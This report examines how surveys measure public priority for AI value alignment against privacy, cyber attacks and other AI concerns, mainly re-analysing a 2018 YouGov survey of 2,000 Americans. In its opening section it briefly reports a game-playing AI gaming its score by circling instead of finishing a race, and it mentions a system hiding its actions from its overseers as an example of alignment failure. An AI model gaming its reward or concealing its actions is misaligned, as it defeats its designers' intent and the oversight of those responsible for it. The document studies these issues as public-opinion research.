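# Public support for AI value alignment compared with privacy, security and other AI concerns

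## What value alignment means and how surveys measure priority

Value alignment is the goal that an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts in accordance with human values and intentions. The term comes from AI research and describes one of many problems that companies and governments may have to manage as AI spreads. Survey researchers call these problems AI governance challenges, and others include data privacy, cyber attacks, biased hiring software and job losses. Pollsters often ask the public about privacy and jobs but hardly ever ask about value alignment by name. Measuring its priority among the public therefore requires first understanding what the term means and what a survey question about it could measure.

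Suppose a driver asks a navigation app for the shortest route home, and the app picks an unlit farm track that saves two hundred metres. The app followed the instruction, but the driver wanted to get home quickly and safely and assumed that this didn't need saying. Researchers have found the same gap in systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical score. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes a program trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. The program went in circles, ran up a high score and never finished the race. This is harmless in a game, but Gabriel is concerned about more powerful systems. Designers can seldom specify a broad goal in full, so they give the system a proxy, and a capable system that pursues an almost correct proxy to the limit can still cause a disaster.

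### Two questions in one phrase

Whether an AI system follows its users' intentions and whose values it should follow are separate questions, because a system can do what its user intends and still act wrongly. If a swindler asks an AI assistant for a persuasive letter to an elderly victim and the assistant writes it, the assistant has followed its user's intentions. Gabriel, who wrote the paper at the AI company DeepMind, argues that following intentions is not enough because they can be misinformed or unethical. He prefers alignment with values, meaning that the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it.

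Gabriel acknowledges that this answer leads to the second question. People hold reasonable moral beliefs that conflict, and somebody has to choose among them. He thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing, rather than to search for the one true moral theory. Researchers have given this question less attention. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), their work has tended to focus on a single operator and a single machine, and much less on the many people one system may affect.

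Gabriel also distinguishes between minimalist and maximalist views of alignment. On the minimalist view, alignment means tying AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes. On the maximalist view, it means aligning AI with the best scheme of values for a whole society or the world. A poll question about "safe" or "controllable" AI measures support for minimalist alignment at most, because someone can strongly want safe AI without having an opinion on whose moral outlook it should follow.

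Value alignment is harder to ask about than privacy. Most people know privacy from their own lives, because they have had a password stolen or noticed an advertisement that followed them from one website to the next, so a pollster can use the word without defining it. Value alignment has to be explained, and respondents then react to the examples and the alarming or soothing words in the explanation. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out a further difficulty: the term "AI" covers chatbots, facial recognition, self-driving cars and much else, so two people who answer the same question may have different technologies in mind.

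Alignment failures also tend to look like other AI problems. Gabriel's examples include chatbots that began to promote abusive content once the public could talk to them freely, which a respondent would probably classify as harmful content. A hiring program that marks down women is biased, and it may also go against what the employer wanted. When a survey lists both "bias" and "value alignment", respondents have to separate concerns that overlap. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also points out that values differ from preferences and that neither is necessarily stable or easy to elicit, a problem that even a perfect explanation of value alignment would not solve.

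### Ways to measure priority

The simplest method is to ask respondents to rate each problem separately, on a scale from "not at all important" to "very important". This measures issue importance, which differs from perceived likelihood, the chance a respondent gives that a problem will affect large numbers of people in a stated period. People may think a dam burst is unlikely and still want the authorities to work hard to prevent one.

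Separate ratings have the advantage that an answer about privacy does not depend on what else is on the list. Their weakness is that respondents can rate every concern as important. *An Introduction to the Application of (case 1) Best-Worst Scaling* (Louviere, Lings and colleagues, 2013) cites evidence that people often give all factors much the same rating when they do not have to weigh one against another. Individuals and cultures also use scales differently, so one person's "somewhat important" may be another's "very important".

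Pollsters can instead show a list and let respondents choose several items. If respondents may tick everything that applies, an empty box may mean that they rejected the item or never read it. Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions* reports that questions that require a definite answer tend to give more accurate results than tick-all lists. A limit, such as "choose up to three", forces some ranking, but the ranking is crude because an item that everybody would put fourth scores zero, the same as an item that nobody cares about.

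A forced choice makes respondents pick between options, so they cannot call everything important. It produces a clear winner but gives little information about how strongly each respondent prefers their choice, because someone who finds privacy slightly more pressing than alignment counts the same as someone who finds alignment absurd.

Best-worst scaling, which many pollsters call MaxDiff, gets more information from each respondent. The researcher shows a small set of items, asks which is the most important and which the least, and repeats this with other sets. In one demonstration, Louviere and his co-authors asked 420 residents of Sydney about six weekend destinations, in ten sets of three. Each destination appeared five times, twice with each of the others, because respondents might infer that the survey was really about an item they saw more often. A destination's score was how many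 times a person marked it "most likely" minus how many times they marked it "least likely", so it ranged from −5 to +5. Comparing every possible pair would have taken 15 questions for the six destinations and 2,556 for the 72 items in their other example.

An invented example about a town council shows the difference from ratings. Five residents rate four services, and all five call every service "very important". The council then shows each resident the four possible sets of three services, so each service appears fifteen times in total.

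| Service (invented data) | Residents who rate it "very important" | Times picked as most important | Times picked as least important | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | 5 of 5 | 13 | 0 | +13 |
| Road repairs | 5 of 5 | 6 | 1 | +5 |
| Street lighting | 5 of 5 | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| Public library | 5 of 5 | 0 | 13 | −13 |

The residents' choices reveal large differences in priority between the services that their ratings don't show at all. The two sets of answers are consistent, because residents can want a library even if most of them would give it up first.

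Behind the counting stands a model of choice. It gives each item a value V and assumes that people choose with some random error, so that the probability of choosing item A as best from a set of three is

P(A) = exp(V_A) / [exp(V_A) + exp(V_B) + exp(V_C)].

The best-minus-worst counts are all the model needs to estimate these values. Pollsters often convert the results into weights that add up to 100, so that an item with a weight of 10 is twice as likely to be chosen as an item with a weight of 5.

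These weights and scores are relative. If the council added a fifth service that nobody wanted, the library's score would rise even though no resident had changed their mind. Louviere, Flynn and Marley warn in *Best-Worst Scaling* that the worst option in a set is not in general unacceptable. A low rank can still be useful. The first published application of the method, in 1992, was about public concern over food safety. Food safety ranked so low among the people sampled that, according to the book, the study helped prevent a costly advertising campaign to convince the public that its food was safe.

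A trade-off question measures support for a goal when pursuing it has a stated drawback. People may find safety rules less attractive, for example, if the rules mean slower progress. In January 2003, Pew Research Center found that 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but 43% did when the question added "even if" American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Both figures are valid, but they answer different questions, and the pollster chooses how serious the drawback is. *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2020) refines this approach. Respondents first state their positions on several political issues, then choose between departures from those positions. An issue is important to someone if they refuse to compromise on it, however they would have rated it on a scale.

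Respondents answer open questions in their own words instead of choosing from a list. The American Association for Public Opinion Research considers these questions good for finding out what is really on people's minds. Open and closed questions can produce very different results. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of five issues, 58% chose it, but 35% named it when there was no list. Open questions may undercount concern about value alignment, because people who worry about machines that ignore human wishes are unlikely to use the technical term.

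### What can distort the answers

People answer survey questions about things they have never considered. Dreksler and colleagues describe one view in political science, that respondents form opinions on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. The polling company Ipsos regularly adds an invented politician to its questionnaires, and in 2022 6% of respondents claimed to know "a great deal" about this person. A "don't know" option lets people say they have no opinion, yet Dreksler and colleagues found one in only 11% of the AI questions in a database that covers surveys from 2014 to 2023. Leaving it out can change the result. If 60 of 100 respondents call a goal important, 20 call it unimportant and 20 choose "don't know", support is 60%. Without that option, support would be 70% if the undecided split evenly.

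Some respondents also agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. This tendency is stronger among people with less education or less information about the subject, so Pew Research Center advises pollsters to offer a choice between two opposing statements instead of asking whether people agree or disagree with one. Questions about value alignment seem especially prone to this problem, since hardly anyone would say that AI should act against human values. *How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025) argues that a survey is a kind of conversation, in which people use the few words available to say what they want to say. Someone who rates alignment "very important" may mainly be expressing distrust of technology companies.

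A bundled item names several goals at once. If a pollster asks whether AI should be "safe, private and fair", a respondent who cares only about privacy can say yes, and the pollster can't tell which goal prompted the answer. On a list of priorities, a bundled item also has an advantage over items that name one goal, because it gives people several reasons to pick it.

The other items on a list also affect people's answers. In January 2002 Pew Research Center asked Americans whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy. When the alternative was "the war on terrorism", only 33% chose domestic policy. People who read a list tend to favour the first items, while people who hear it over the telephone tend to favour the last. Random order spreads this bias evenly over the items but doesn't remove it, which matters for a long list like the thirteen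 problems in the American survey of 2018. Earlier questions can also affect answers to later ones, so a set of questions about killer robots can bias the answers to a neutral question about AI that follows it.

A survey's sponsor can also affect its results. In medicine, industry-funded studies reach conclusions more favourable to industry. Dreksler and colleagues see a similar risk in opinion research, where an organisation may slant a question or publish only the results that suit it. Companies that sell AI and groups that campaign against it both have reasons to do this. A sponsored survey's figures may still be correct, but the sponsor's interest is a good reason to check the wording of the question before relying on the press release.

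Survey results also depend on who answers, however well the questions are written. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, so pollsters can estimate how much error chance is likely to produce. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who give a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. If half of 1,000 people give that answer, the margin is about 3 percentage points; for a subgroup of 200, it is about 7. If a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true figure. A two-point lead for one item over another may therefore be due to chance. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered to take surveys, often for a reward. Pollsters can weight the panel to match the population in age, sex and education, but they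 cannot be sure that volunteers think like everyone else, and the margin of error does not account for that difference. Some volunteers also answer carelessly. Pew researchers found that 4 to 7% of respondents in opt-in polls gave bogus answers, which were systematically skewed towards positive responses. Most published surveys on AI use cheaper recruitment of this kind. Of 112 studies whose sampling Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments.

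## The 2018 American survey of thirteen AI challenges

In June 2018 the polling company YouGov asked 2,000 American adults about thirteen problems that AI might cause, including value alignment, data privacy, cyber attacks and biased hiring. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) report the results in *Artificial Intelligence*. The two political scientists then worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which was part of the University of Oxford. They asked the same questions about every problem, so their figures allow a direct comparison between alignment and the other problems, which few other surveys do.

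The survey measured American opinion in 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. Its questionnaire described OpenAI as a non-profit organisation. YouGov asked 493 people which products use AI, and 63% ticked virtual assistants such as Siri, but only 36% ticked Google Search. Many respondents were therefore judging the risks of a technology they didn't recognise in their daily lives.

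### How the survey worked

Each respondent saw five of the thirteen challenges, chosen at random and shown one at a time in random order. After reading a short explanation of each challenge, respondents answered three questions: how likely it was to affect large numbers of people in the United States within ten years, how likely it was to affect large numbers of people around the world, and how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage it carefully over the same ten years.

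For the two likelihood questions, respondents chose one of seven bands, from "very unlikely" (less than a 5% chance) to "very likely" (more than 95%). The researchers converted each band into a single number, counting "somewhat likely" (60 to 80%) as 70%. Respondents rated importance as "not at all important" (0), "not too important" (1), "somewhat important" (2) or "very important" (3). They could also answer "I don't know" to any of the three questions.

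Each of the 2,000 respondents rated the importance of five challenges, giving 10,000 ratings, or about 770 per challenge. This kept the questionnaire short, but it means that a comparison between two challenges is mostly a comparison between different people. Only about one respondent in eight rated both value alignment and data privacy. Respondents rated each challenge on its own, so nobody had to say which of the two mattered more.

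YouGov interviewed 2,387 members of its online panel and kept the 2,000 who best matched a random sample of American adults in gender, age, race and education. It then weighted the answers, partly by how people had voted in the 2016 presidential election. The weighted sample resembles the adult population in these respects, but it includes only people who chose to join the panel. Zhang and Dafoe (2020) registered their analysis plan in advance, so they could not try many calculations and publish the most striking. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, they also point out that earlier large surveys covered several AI problems without using the same wording for each.

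### Where value alignment ranked

On average, respondents rated each of the thirteen challenges between "somewhat important" and "very important", and only 0.15 points on a three-point scale separated the highest average from the lowest. The following table combines the averages in GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* with the shares of "very important" answers in GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*. The last two columns show mean importance multiplied by mean likelihood, so a challenge scores well if people think it both important and likely. The highest possible score is 3.

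| Challenge | Mean importance (0–3) | "Very important" | Likelihood, US | Likelihood, world | Importance × likelihood, US | Importance × likelihood, world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 2.62 | 64% | 67% | 69% | 1.75 | 1.80 |
| Cyber attacks | 2.59 | 62% | 66% | 69% | 1.71 | 1.80 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.58 | 58% | 55% | 62% | 1.42 | 1.61 |
| Surveillance | 2.56 | 59% | 69% | 71% | 1.77 | 1.82 |
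| Autonomous vehicles | 2.56 | 59% | 62% | 61% | 1.58 | 1.56 |
| **Value alignment** | **2.55** | **56%** | **60%** | **64%** | **1.54** | **1.63** |
| Hiring bias | 2.54 | 57% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 | 1.58 |
| Digital manipulation | 2.53 | 58% | 69% | 71% | 1.74 | 1.80 |
| Criminal justice bias | 2.53 | 56% | 56% | 58% | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| Disease diagnosis | 2.52 | 56% | 60% | 63% | 1.52 | 1.58 |
| US–China arms race | 2.52 | 56% | 60% | 63% | 1.52 | 1.60 |
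| Technological unemployment | 2.50 | 54% | 62% | 65% | 1.56 | 1.62 |
| Critical AI systems failure | 2.47 | 53% | 55% | 58% | 1.36 | 1.44 |

Some of these labels are much shorter than what respondents read. "Digital manipulation" meant using AI to spread fake and harmful content online, and "technological unemployment" meant guaranteeing a good standard of living to people who lose their jobs to automation. "Critical AI systems failure" meant accidents that could kill a tenth of humanity or more. The heading for value alignment described the goal as systems that are "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", which combines three qualities in one item.

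Value alignment ranked sixth of the thirteen challenges by mean importance. It ranked eighth by the share of respondents who answered "very important", with hiring bias and digital manipulation overtaking it, and ninth when "somewhat important" answers were added. It fell because almost 15% of respondents answered "I don't know" about alignment, one of the higher rates among the challenges, which lowers any share calculated from all respondents. Among those who gave an opinion, alignment ranked sixth.

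| Measure | Value alignment | Its rank among 13 | Top challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean importance | 2.55 | 6th | Data privacy, 2.62 |
| "Very important", all respondents | 56% | 8th | Data privacy, 64% |
| "Very" or "somewhat important", all respondents | 77% | 9th | Data privacy, 81% |
| "Very important", those with an opinion | 66% | 6th | Data privacy, 73% |
| Importance × likelihood, US | 1.54 | 7th | Surveillance, 1.77 |
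| Importance × likelihood, world | 1.63 | 5th | Surveillance, 1.82 |

Alignment ranked in the middle of the list on every measure, but its place varied from fifth to ninth. Citing only the higher rank to promote alignment, or only the lower one to play it down, would make too much of tiny differences. On the worldwide measure, for instance, alignment scored 0.01 higher than technological unemployment and 0.02 higher than autonomous weapons.

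Respondents called alignment very important and gave every other AI challenge a high rating too, but they rated AI itself below most other global risks. At the start of the survey, each respondent rated five of fifteen such risks, including food crises, terrorist attacks and harmful consequences of AI. The 573 people asked about AI gave it a 45% chance of causing serious harm worldwide within ten years, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest on the list. They rated the size of the damage at 2.29 on a scale from 0 to 4, and only the failure to address climate change scored lower. Large-scale cyber attacks got 68% and 2.85.

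### How much of the ranking is chance

A different sample of 2,000 Americans would have produced slightly different averages, and with scores this close, the order could easily have changed. GovAI published the number of people who gave each answer, so readers can work out how much chance might have affected the results.

| Answer | Value alignment | Data privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Very important (3) | 442 | 524 |
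| Somewhat important (2) | 164 | 138 |
| Not too important (1) | 52 | 38 |
| Not at all important (0) | 13 | 11 |
| People with an opinion | 671 | 711 |

Leaving out the people who did not know, the mean for value alignment is

(442 × 3 + 164 × 2 + 52 × 1 + 13 × 0) / 671 = 1,706 / 671 ≈ 2.54.

The same calculation for data privacy gives 1,886 / 711 ≈ 2.65, which is 0.11 higher than for alignment. A gap of this size would result if 11 in every 100 respondents had answered one step higher for privacy than for alignment and the rest had given the same answer for both.

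The standard error measures how far such a gap would typically stray from its true value through chance alone. It depends on how much individual answers vary and how many there are. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.519 for alignment and 0.426 for privacy, which gives

standard error of the gap = √(0.519/671 + 0.426/711) ≈ 0.037.

The 95% range is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 0.04 to 0.18. If Americans had considered the two challenges equally important, a gap of 0.11 or more in either direction would have appeared in about 3 in 1,000 samples. The calculation treats the two groups of respondents as separate, but a few people rated both challenges. Someone who rates one highly probably rates the other highly too, so the true standard error is likely to be slightly smaller.

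The unweighted mean for cyber attacks is 2.59, which is 0.04 above alignment, and the standard error of that gap is also 0.04. Surveillance is 0.02 above alignment. Critical AI systems failure, at the bottom of the table, is 0.06 below alignment, again with a standard error of 0.04. Data privacy is the only one of the twelve other challenges whose unweighted gap from alignment is more than twice its standard error, so alignment is statistically tied with the other eleven.

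Even data privacy's lead over alignment calls for some caution, because comparing alignment with twelve other challenges gives a good chance of finding at least one "significant" gap by luck. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0042 for twelve. GovAI used the same correction when comparing the American and worldwide likelihoods. The privacy gap, with a p-value of 0.003, just passes. It would fail if all thirteen challenges were compared with one another, because the 78 pairs would lower the threshold to 0.0006.

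Weighting makes the lead even less certain. With YouGov's weights, which correct for groups that are over- or underrepresented in the sample, the gap shrinks to 0.08. A gap of that size has a p-value of about 0.02, which is too high to pass the corrected threshold. The true p-value is probably higher, because weights usually also increase the standard error.

The gap in the published averages is only 0.07. Zhang and Dafoe replaced every "I don't know" with the overall average, which pulls each challenge's score towards that average. Critical AI systems failure, for example, has a weighted mean of 2.46 among people with an opinion and 2.47 in the published table. The effect is small, but the differences between challenges in the ranking are also small.

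The difference between privacy and alignment is clearer in the share of people who answered "very important". Without weights, the share is 65% for privacy and 56% for alignment, a difference of 8.5 points with a margin of error of about 4.8 points. Part of this difference arises because more people answered "I don't know" about alignment. Taking all the calculations together, Americans probably considered data privacy somewhat more important than value alignment in June 2018. The survey gives no good reason to think that they considered cyber attacks or surveillance more important than alignment.

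### The difference in perceived likelihood

AI-assisted surveillance has the highest score for importance multiplied by likelihood in the United States, at 1.77, compared with 1.54 for value alignment. Almost all of this 15% lead comes from likelihood. Respondents gave surveillance a 69% chance of affecting large numbers of Americans within ten years and alignment a 60% chance, but their importance ratings for the two differed by only 0.01.

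The gap in likelihood between surveillance and alignment is also far too large to be due to chance. The unweighted gap is about 10 points, with a standard error of 1.5. The difference is greatest among people who felt sure, with 24% considering it more than 95% likely that surveillance would affect many Americans, compared with 13% for alignment. Data privacy also leads alignment mainly because respondents rated it as more likely. Its combined score is 14% higher than alignment's, while its likelihood score is 11% higher and its importance score 3% higher.

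Zhang and Dafoe group the challenges by how likely and how important respondents considered them. Data privacy, cyber attacks, surveillance and digital manipulation rank highest on the two measures combined. Value alignment is in a middle group with autonomous vehicles, hiring bias, the arms race, disease diagnosis and unemployment, which respondents considered about 7 points less likely and marginally less important than the top group. They rated criminal justice bias and critical AI systems failure another 5 points less likely. Autonomous weapons don't fit the grouping well because respondents ranked them third on importance but last on likelihood in the United States, perhaps because they expected such weapons to kill people elsewhere.

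News coverage may explain part of the gap. The researchers note that the media were widely covering the four leading problems at the time. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified before Congress on 10 and 11 April 2018 about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' personal data. Cambridge Analytica announced its closure on 2 May, five weeks before the survey began. Respondents who had read about this for weeks had a recent example of a privacy violation in mind, but there had been no comparable scandal about a system that pursued the wrong goal.

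Respondents considered the value alignment challenge 3.6 points more likely to affect people around the world than people in the United States, the second-largest difference after the 7.6 points for autonomous weapons. For the whole world, its likelihood rises to 64% and its combined score to fifth place. Respondents gave the world a significantly higher likelihood than their own country for eleven of the thirteen challenges, so the difference for alignment partly reflects a general tendency to expect problems elsewhere.

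These percentages are poor forecasts. Zhang and Dafoe note that the average answers about fifteen global risks, given on the same seven-band scale, would imply about eight worldwide disasters within ten years. They suggest that people may have favored answers near the middle option, a 40 to 60% chance, and advise against taking the numbers literally. The comparison between challenges is more reliable than any single figure, since this tendency would affect them all.

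The question about likelihood was also worded awkwardly. The survey phrased most challenges as goals, such as "Protect data privacy", and asked respondents how likely "this AI governance challenge" was to affect people. Most presumably thought of the harm the goal was meant to prevent. But a respondent could also read the question as asking how many people the effort to make AI safe would reach, and give a high number out of optimism.

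Multiplying the two ratings is also questionable because it may count likelihood twice. Zhang and Dafoe suspect that respondents already rated unlikely dangers as less important. If so, the combined score puts alignment further behind surveillance than respondents would have. The separate ratings are a better guide. Americans considered managing alignment about as important as managing surveillance, but thought alignment failures were much less likely than surveillance to affect many people by 2028.

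### Age and computer science degrees

Ratings differed much more between groups of respondents than between challenges. About 85% of people aged 73 and over, the oldest group, called each challenge very important, compared with 40% of those under 38. That is a gap of 45 points, while only 11 points separated data privacy, the challenge most often called very important, from critical AI systems failure, the one least often called very important.

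Zhang and Dafoe also used a regression to estimate the effect of age, controlling for gender, education, income, party and other characteristics. On a scale from 0 to 3, people aged 54 to 72 rated the importance of managing the challenges 0.35 points higher than people under 38 did, and people over 72 rated it 0.44 points higher. People aged 38 to 53 did not differ significantly from the youngest group. There were also no significant differences between men and women, or among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

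People with a degree in computer science or engineering gave ratings 0.35 points lower than people without one. Programming experience had almost no association with ratings in the researchers' table (coefficient −0.01, standard error 0.07), although their text at one point calls it a strong predictor. Degree holders also supported the development of AI more than others, which fits with being less worried about it. Their training may have taught them that some dangers are exaggerated, or people who like technology may be more likely to study it. A single survey cannot show which explanation is right.

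The survey provides little evidence on how groups differ in their views of value alignment. The regression allowed the effect of age to differ from one challenge to the next, so the published coefficients strictly apply only to the baseline challenge, hiring bias. The researchers left out the additional terms for alignment and the other challenges to save space. Only 195 respondents had a relevant degree, and because each respondent rated five of the thirteen challenges, about 75 of them rated alignment. The margin of error for a percentage in a group that size can reach 11 points. Older people rated nearly all the challenges higher than younger people did, but these data don't support the claim that, for example, engineers care less about alignment than about privacy.

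The average ratings also depend on the sample's age mix. If 10% of the sample moved from the youngest group to the oldest, the average rating would rise by about 0.04, as much as the gap between alignment and cyber attacks. The ratings for all challenges would rise by roughly the same amount, so their order would change little.

Respondents rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage each challenge, so a high rating does not show confidence in those institutions. In another part of the survey, 41% of respondents expressed at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public interest, and 26% said the same of the federal government. Many people evidently thought it very important for institutions they distrusted to manage these challenges.

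### Cooperation with China

Value alignment came first on one question, which asked how likely it was that the United States and China could cooperate on AI problems. Each respondent rated three of five areas. Zhang and Dafoe report an average likelihood of 48% for value alignment and 40%, the lowest, for preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties. The published answers give averages of about 45% for cyber attacks, 43% for a ban on autonomous weapons and 40% for supporting people who lose their jobs to automation.

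More than 1,100 people rated each area, so the estimates are more precise than those for importance. Without weights, alignment leads cyber attacks by 3.3 points, with a standard error of 1.2. The difference remains statistically significant after correction for the four comparisons between alignment and other areas.

The researchers find the low figure for surveillance unsurprising because the two governments approach human rights so differently. They do not say why alignment came first. One plausible reason is that neither country gains from machines that harm their own users, whereas each might gain from cyber attacks and autonomous weapons. Another is that respondents to the question about cooperation saw only the heading "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". This sounds agreeable and mentions no sacrifice, whereas a ban on weapons is a far more definite commitment.

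Cooperation on alignment ranked first of the five areas, but only 28% of respondents put the chance of it above 60%, and 32% put it below 40%. The question followed an experiment in which everybody read that an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning and some also read warnings of catastrophe, which may have lowered expectations in all five areas. It measured what people thought achievable, and somebody can believe that cooperation on alignment is easy and still give it a low priority.

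### Later surveys by the same centre

Public opinion about AI may have changed since June 2018, which could be checked by asking the public about the same thirteen challenges again. GovAI ran another survey about AI in January and February 2023, with 4,000 respondents in the United States and 9,350 in ten European countries. The American respondents included 775 people who had taken part in 2018, so it was possible to see whether individuals had changed their minds as well as whether the average had moved.

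In April 2023, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues published *Preliminary Survey Results*, which reports answers to one question, whether AI is a technology that requires careful management. In the United States, agreement rose from 83% in 2018 to 91%. The share who "totally" agreed rose from 52% to 71%, and the share who did not know fell by 6 points. The researchers concede that the statement invites agreement, but argue that the increase is still informative because the wording stayed almost the same.

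Americans had become more convinced that AI should be managed carefully, but this doesn't show which problems they wanted managed first. If concern about every challenge rose equally, alignment would still be in the middle of the list. If the publicity around ChatGPT, released two months before the survey, made people think harder about machines that act on their own, alignment may have gained on privacy. The preliminary release has no figures on which AI governance issues the public knew about or which worried people most, though Dreksler and colleagues said a later report would cover both. Even that report might not be directly comparable with the 2018 ratings, because worrying about an issue is different from considering it important.

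Machine learning researchers answered comparable questions in September and October 2019. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares their answers with the public's answers from the 2018 survey, so it adds no newer data on public opinion. The middling rank of value alignment is based on what Americans told YouGov over nine days in June 2018, when the Facebook hearings were still fresh in their minds.

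## How value alignment is explained to respondents

Few Americans in 2018 could have known what AI researchers meant by value alignment, so the 783 people who saw the item in YouGov's survey had to judge it from a heading and two sentences. The heading in GovAI's questionnaire was "Make sure AI systems are safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". Below it, respondents read that AI systems will increasingly make decisions without human input as they become more advanced. They also read that these systems might unintentionally go against their users' values while doing the jobs "they are programmed to do", for example by physically harming people.

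### The 2018 item phrase by phrase

The heading covers three goals, and a system can meet one without the others. For example, a bank's loan program may injure nobody and work reliably but apply a rule that most customers consider unfair.

Other researchers have asked about such qualities separately. *From tools to thieves* (2025) had people rate separate statements about whether AI produces accurate output, whether it will have a positive effect on most people, and whether it will be safe and secure to use. The researchers combined the answers into a single trust index, but they could have reported each one separately. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) also has one group of questions about loss of human control and another about whether safety testing works.

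The explanation under the 2018 heading begins with decisions made without human input, which some people dislike whatever values the machine follows. The next phrase, about systems doing the jobs they are programmed to do, comes closest to what researchers mean by misalignment, because it describes a machine that carries out its task but still does something its users never wanted.

The word "unintentionally" limits the problem to accidents. The description therefore excludes a system that hides its actions from the people in charge of it, although that would be a serious failure of alignment. For the global risks at the start of the same survey, the researchers defined harm from AI more broadly, as "intended or unintended consequences".

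The wording shown to respondents is also inconsistent about whose values count. The heading refers to human values in general, but the explanation refers to the values of a system's users. These can conflict, for instance when the owner of a self-driving car wants to arrive quickly and pedestrians want it to slow down. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of Germans and Americans, defines alignment by the intentions and values of developers or deployers, which may differ from both.

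The item's only example is physical harm, which almost everybody opposes. An example such as a chatbot that refuses to joke about religion would have divided respondents. The item therefore measures support for what Gabriel calls minimalist alignment, the avoidance of unsafe outcomes.

The explanation also gives no reason why the problem is hard. People who rated hiring bias read that algorithms learn discrimination from biased data and that users may not understand how a program reaches its decisions, but those who rated alignment read nothing comparable about why a program that does its job would harm anyone. Many may have imagined a bug that a competent programmer could fix. Alignment is hard because designers can seldom write down everything they want.

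### How it compares with the privacy items

The data privacy item was much closer to respondents' everyday lives than the alignment item. It mentioned medical records, social media content and financial transactions, which most respondents have, and described the collection of such data as already happening. The surveillance item named governments, companies and employers as possible culprits, while the alignment item named no culprit and no existing product.

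Ten of the thirteen explanations described what AI was already doing or could already do. The other three, for alignment, unemployment and critical AI systems failure, were entirely about the future. These three issues averaged 2.51 for importance, compared with 2.56 for the other ten. The issues differ in too many other ways for tense alone to explain the gap, but people may well find a threat more pressing when they can already see it.

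Privacy appeared in two items, since the surveillance heading was about preventing violations of "privacy and civil liberties". The item on cyber attacks also mentioned the theft of sensitive information. This overlap did not lower alignment's rating, because respondents rated every challenge separately. But it means that counting the top four challenges in the combined ranking as unrelated worries exaggerates how many kinds of concern came ahead of alignment.

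Several items also covered machines that cause harm by accident. One was about the safety of self-driving cars, and the item on the arms race included a warning about military systems that the United States and China might not fully understand or control. A respondent who cared about alignment in a broad sense had reason to rate all of these highly.

### Why the deadliest item scored lowest

The explanation of critical AI systems failure opens with the same words as the alignment explanation, about AI systems becoming more advanced. It then mentions military uses, power grids, highways and hospital networks, and ends with the possibility of failures or accidents killing 10 percent or more of all humans. Yet respondents rated this item the least important of the thirteen on average, with a mean of 2.47 compared with 2.55 for alignment.

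In discussing this result, Zhang and Dafoe describe the alignment item as an abstract account of the problem plus what sounds like harm to individuals, and they consider mass death far more important if it happened. They conclude that respondents gave lower importance ratings to outcomes they thought less likely, and that readers should interpret all the importance ratings this way.

The survey's own likelihood figures allow a test of this explanation. If people judge importance by expected harm, they multiply the probability P of a problem by its severity S. The failure item then scores below alignment only if

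P(failure) × S(failure) < P(alignment) × S(alignment).

Respondents gave failure a 55.2% chance of affecting many Americans and alignment a 60.4% chance, so

S(failure) / S(alignment) < 60.4 / 55.2 ≈ 1.09.

Respondents would have to consider the death of a tenth of humanity at most 9% worse than AI systems that harm some of their users, which hardly anyone can have meant. The probability scale had a band for chances below 5%, and only 7% of respondents chose it for the failure item. Zhang and Dafoe could reply that people lean towards the middle of such a scale and privately thought mass death much less likely, but the small share who chose that band suggests otherwise.

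Comparing all thirteen challenges gives the explanation some support. The correlation between average likelihood in the United States and average importance is 0.42, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. With only thirteen items, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 15% of the time. The correlation rises to 0.62 without autonomous weapons, which had the lowest likelihood but one of the highest importance ratings. It falls to 0.26 without the failure item, which prompted the explanation. A straight line fitted to the other twelve predicts an importance score of 2.54 for failure, so its lower likelihood accounts for only a small part of its low score.

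Some respondents may also have given the scenario a low rating because they dismissed it as science fiction. About 27% put the chance of critical failures affecting many Americans below 40%, compared with 20% for alignment. But 29% did so for autonomous weapons, which still ranked third for importance, so doubt about a danger evidently didn't stop people from wanting someone to manage it.

A simpler explanation is that many people responded to the heading, "Prevent critical AI systems failures", which doesn't mention deaths. The 10 percent figure appears only at the end of the description's last sentence. According to GovAI, the median respondent finished the survey in 13 minutes. With about fifty answers to give, that left roughly fifteen seconds for each, including reading time. GovAI also found signs of carelessness among fast respondents, who were less likely to select the options containing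 the word "robots" when asked which technologies use robotics.

This would also explain the likelihood score. A 55% chance that AI failures disrupt power supplies or hospitals by 2028 is a far less surprising forecast than a 55% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity. People who had such disruptions in mind had no reason to rate the item above alignment, whose heading named three attractive qualities.

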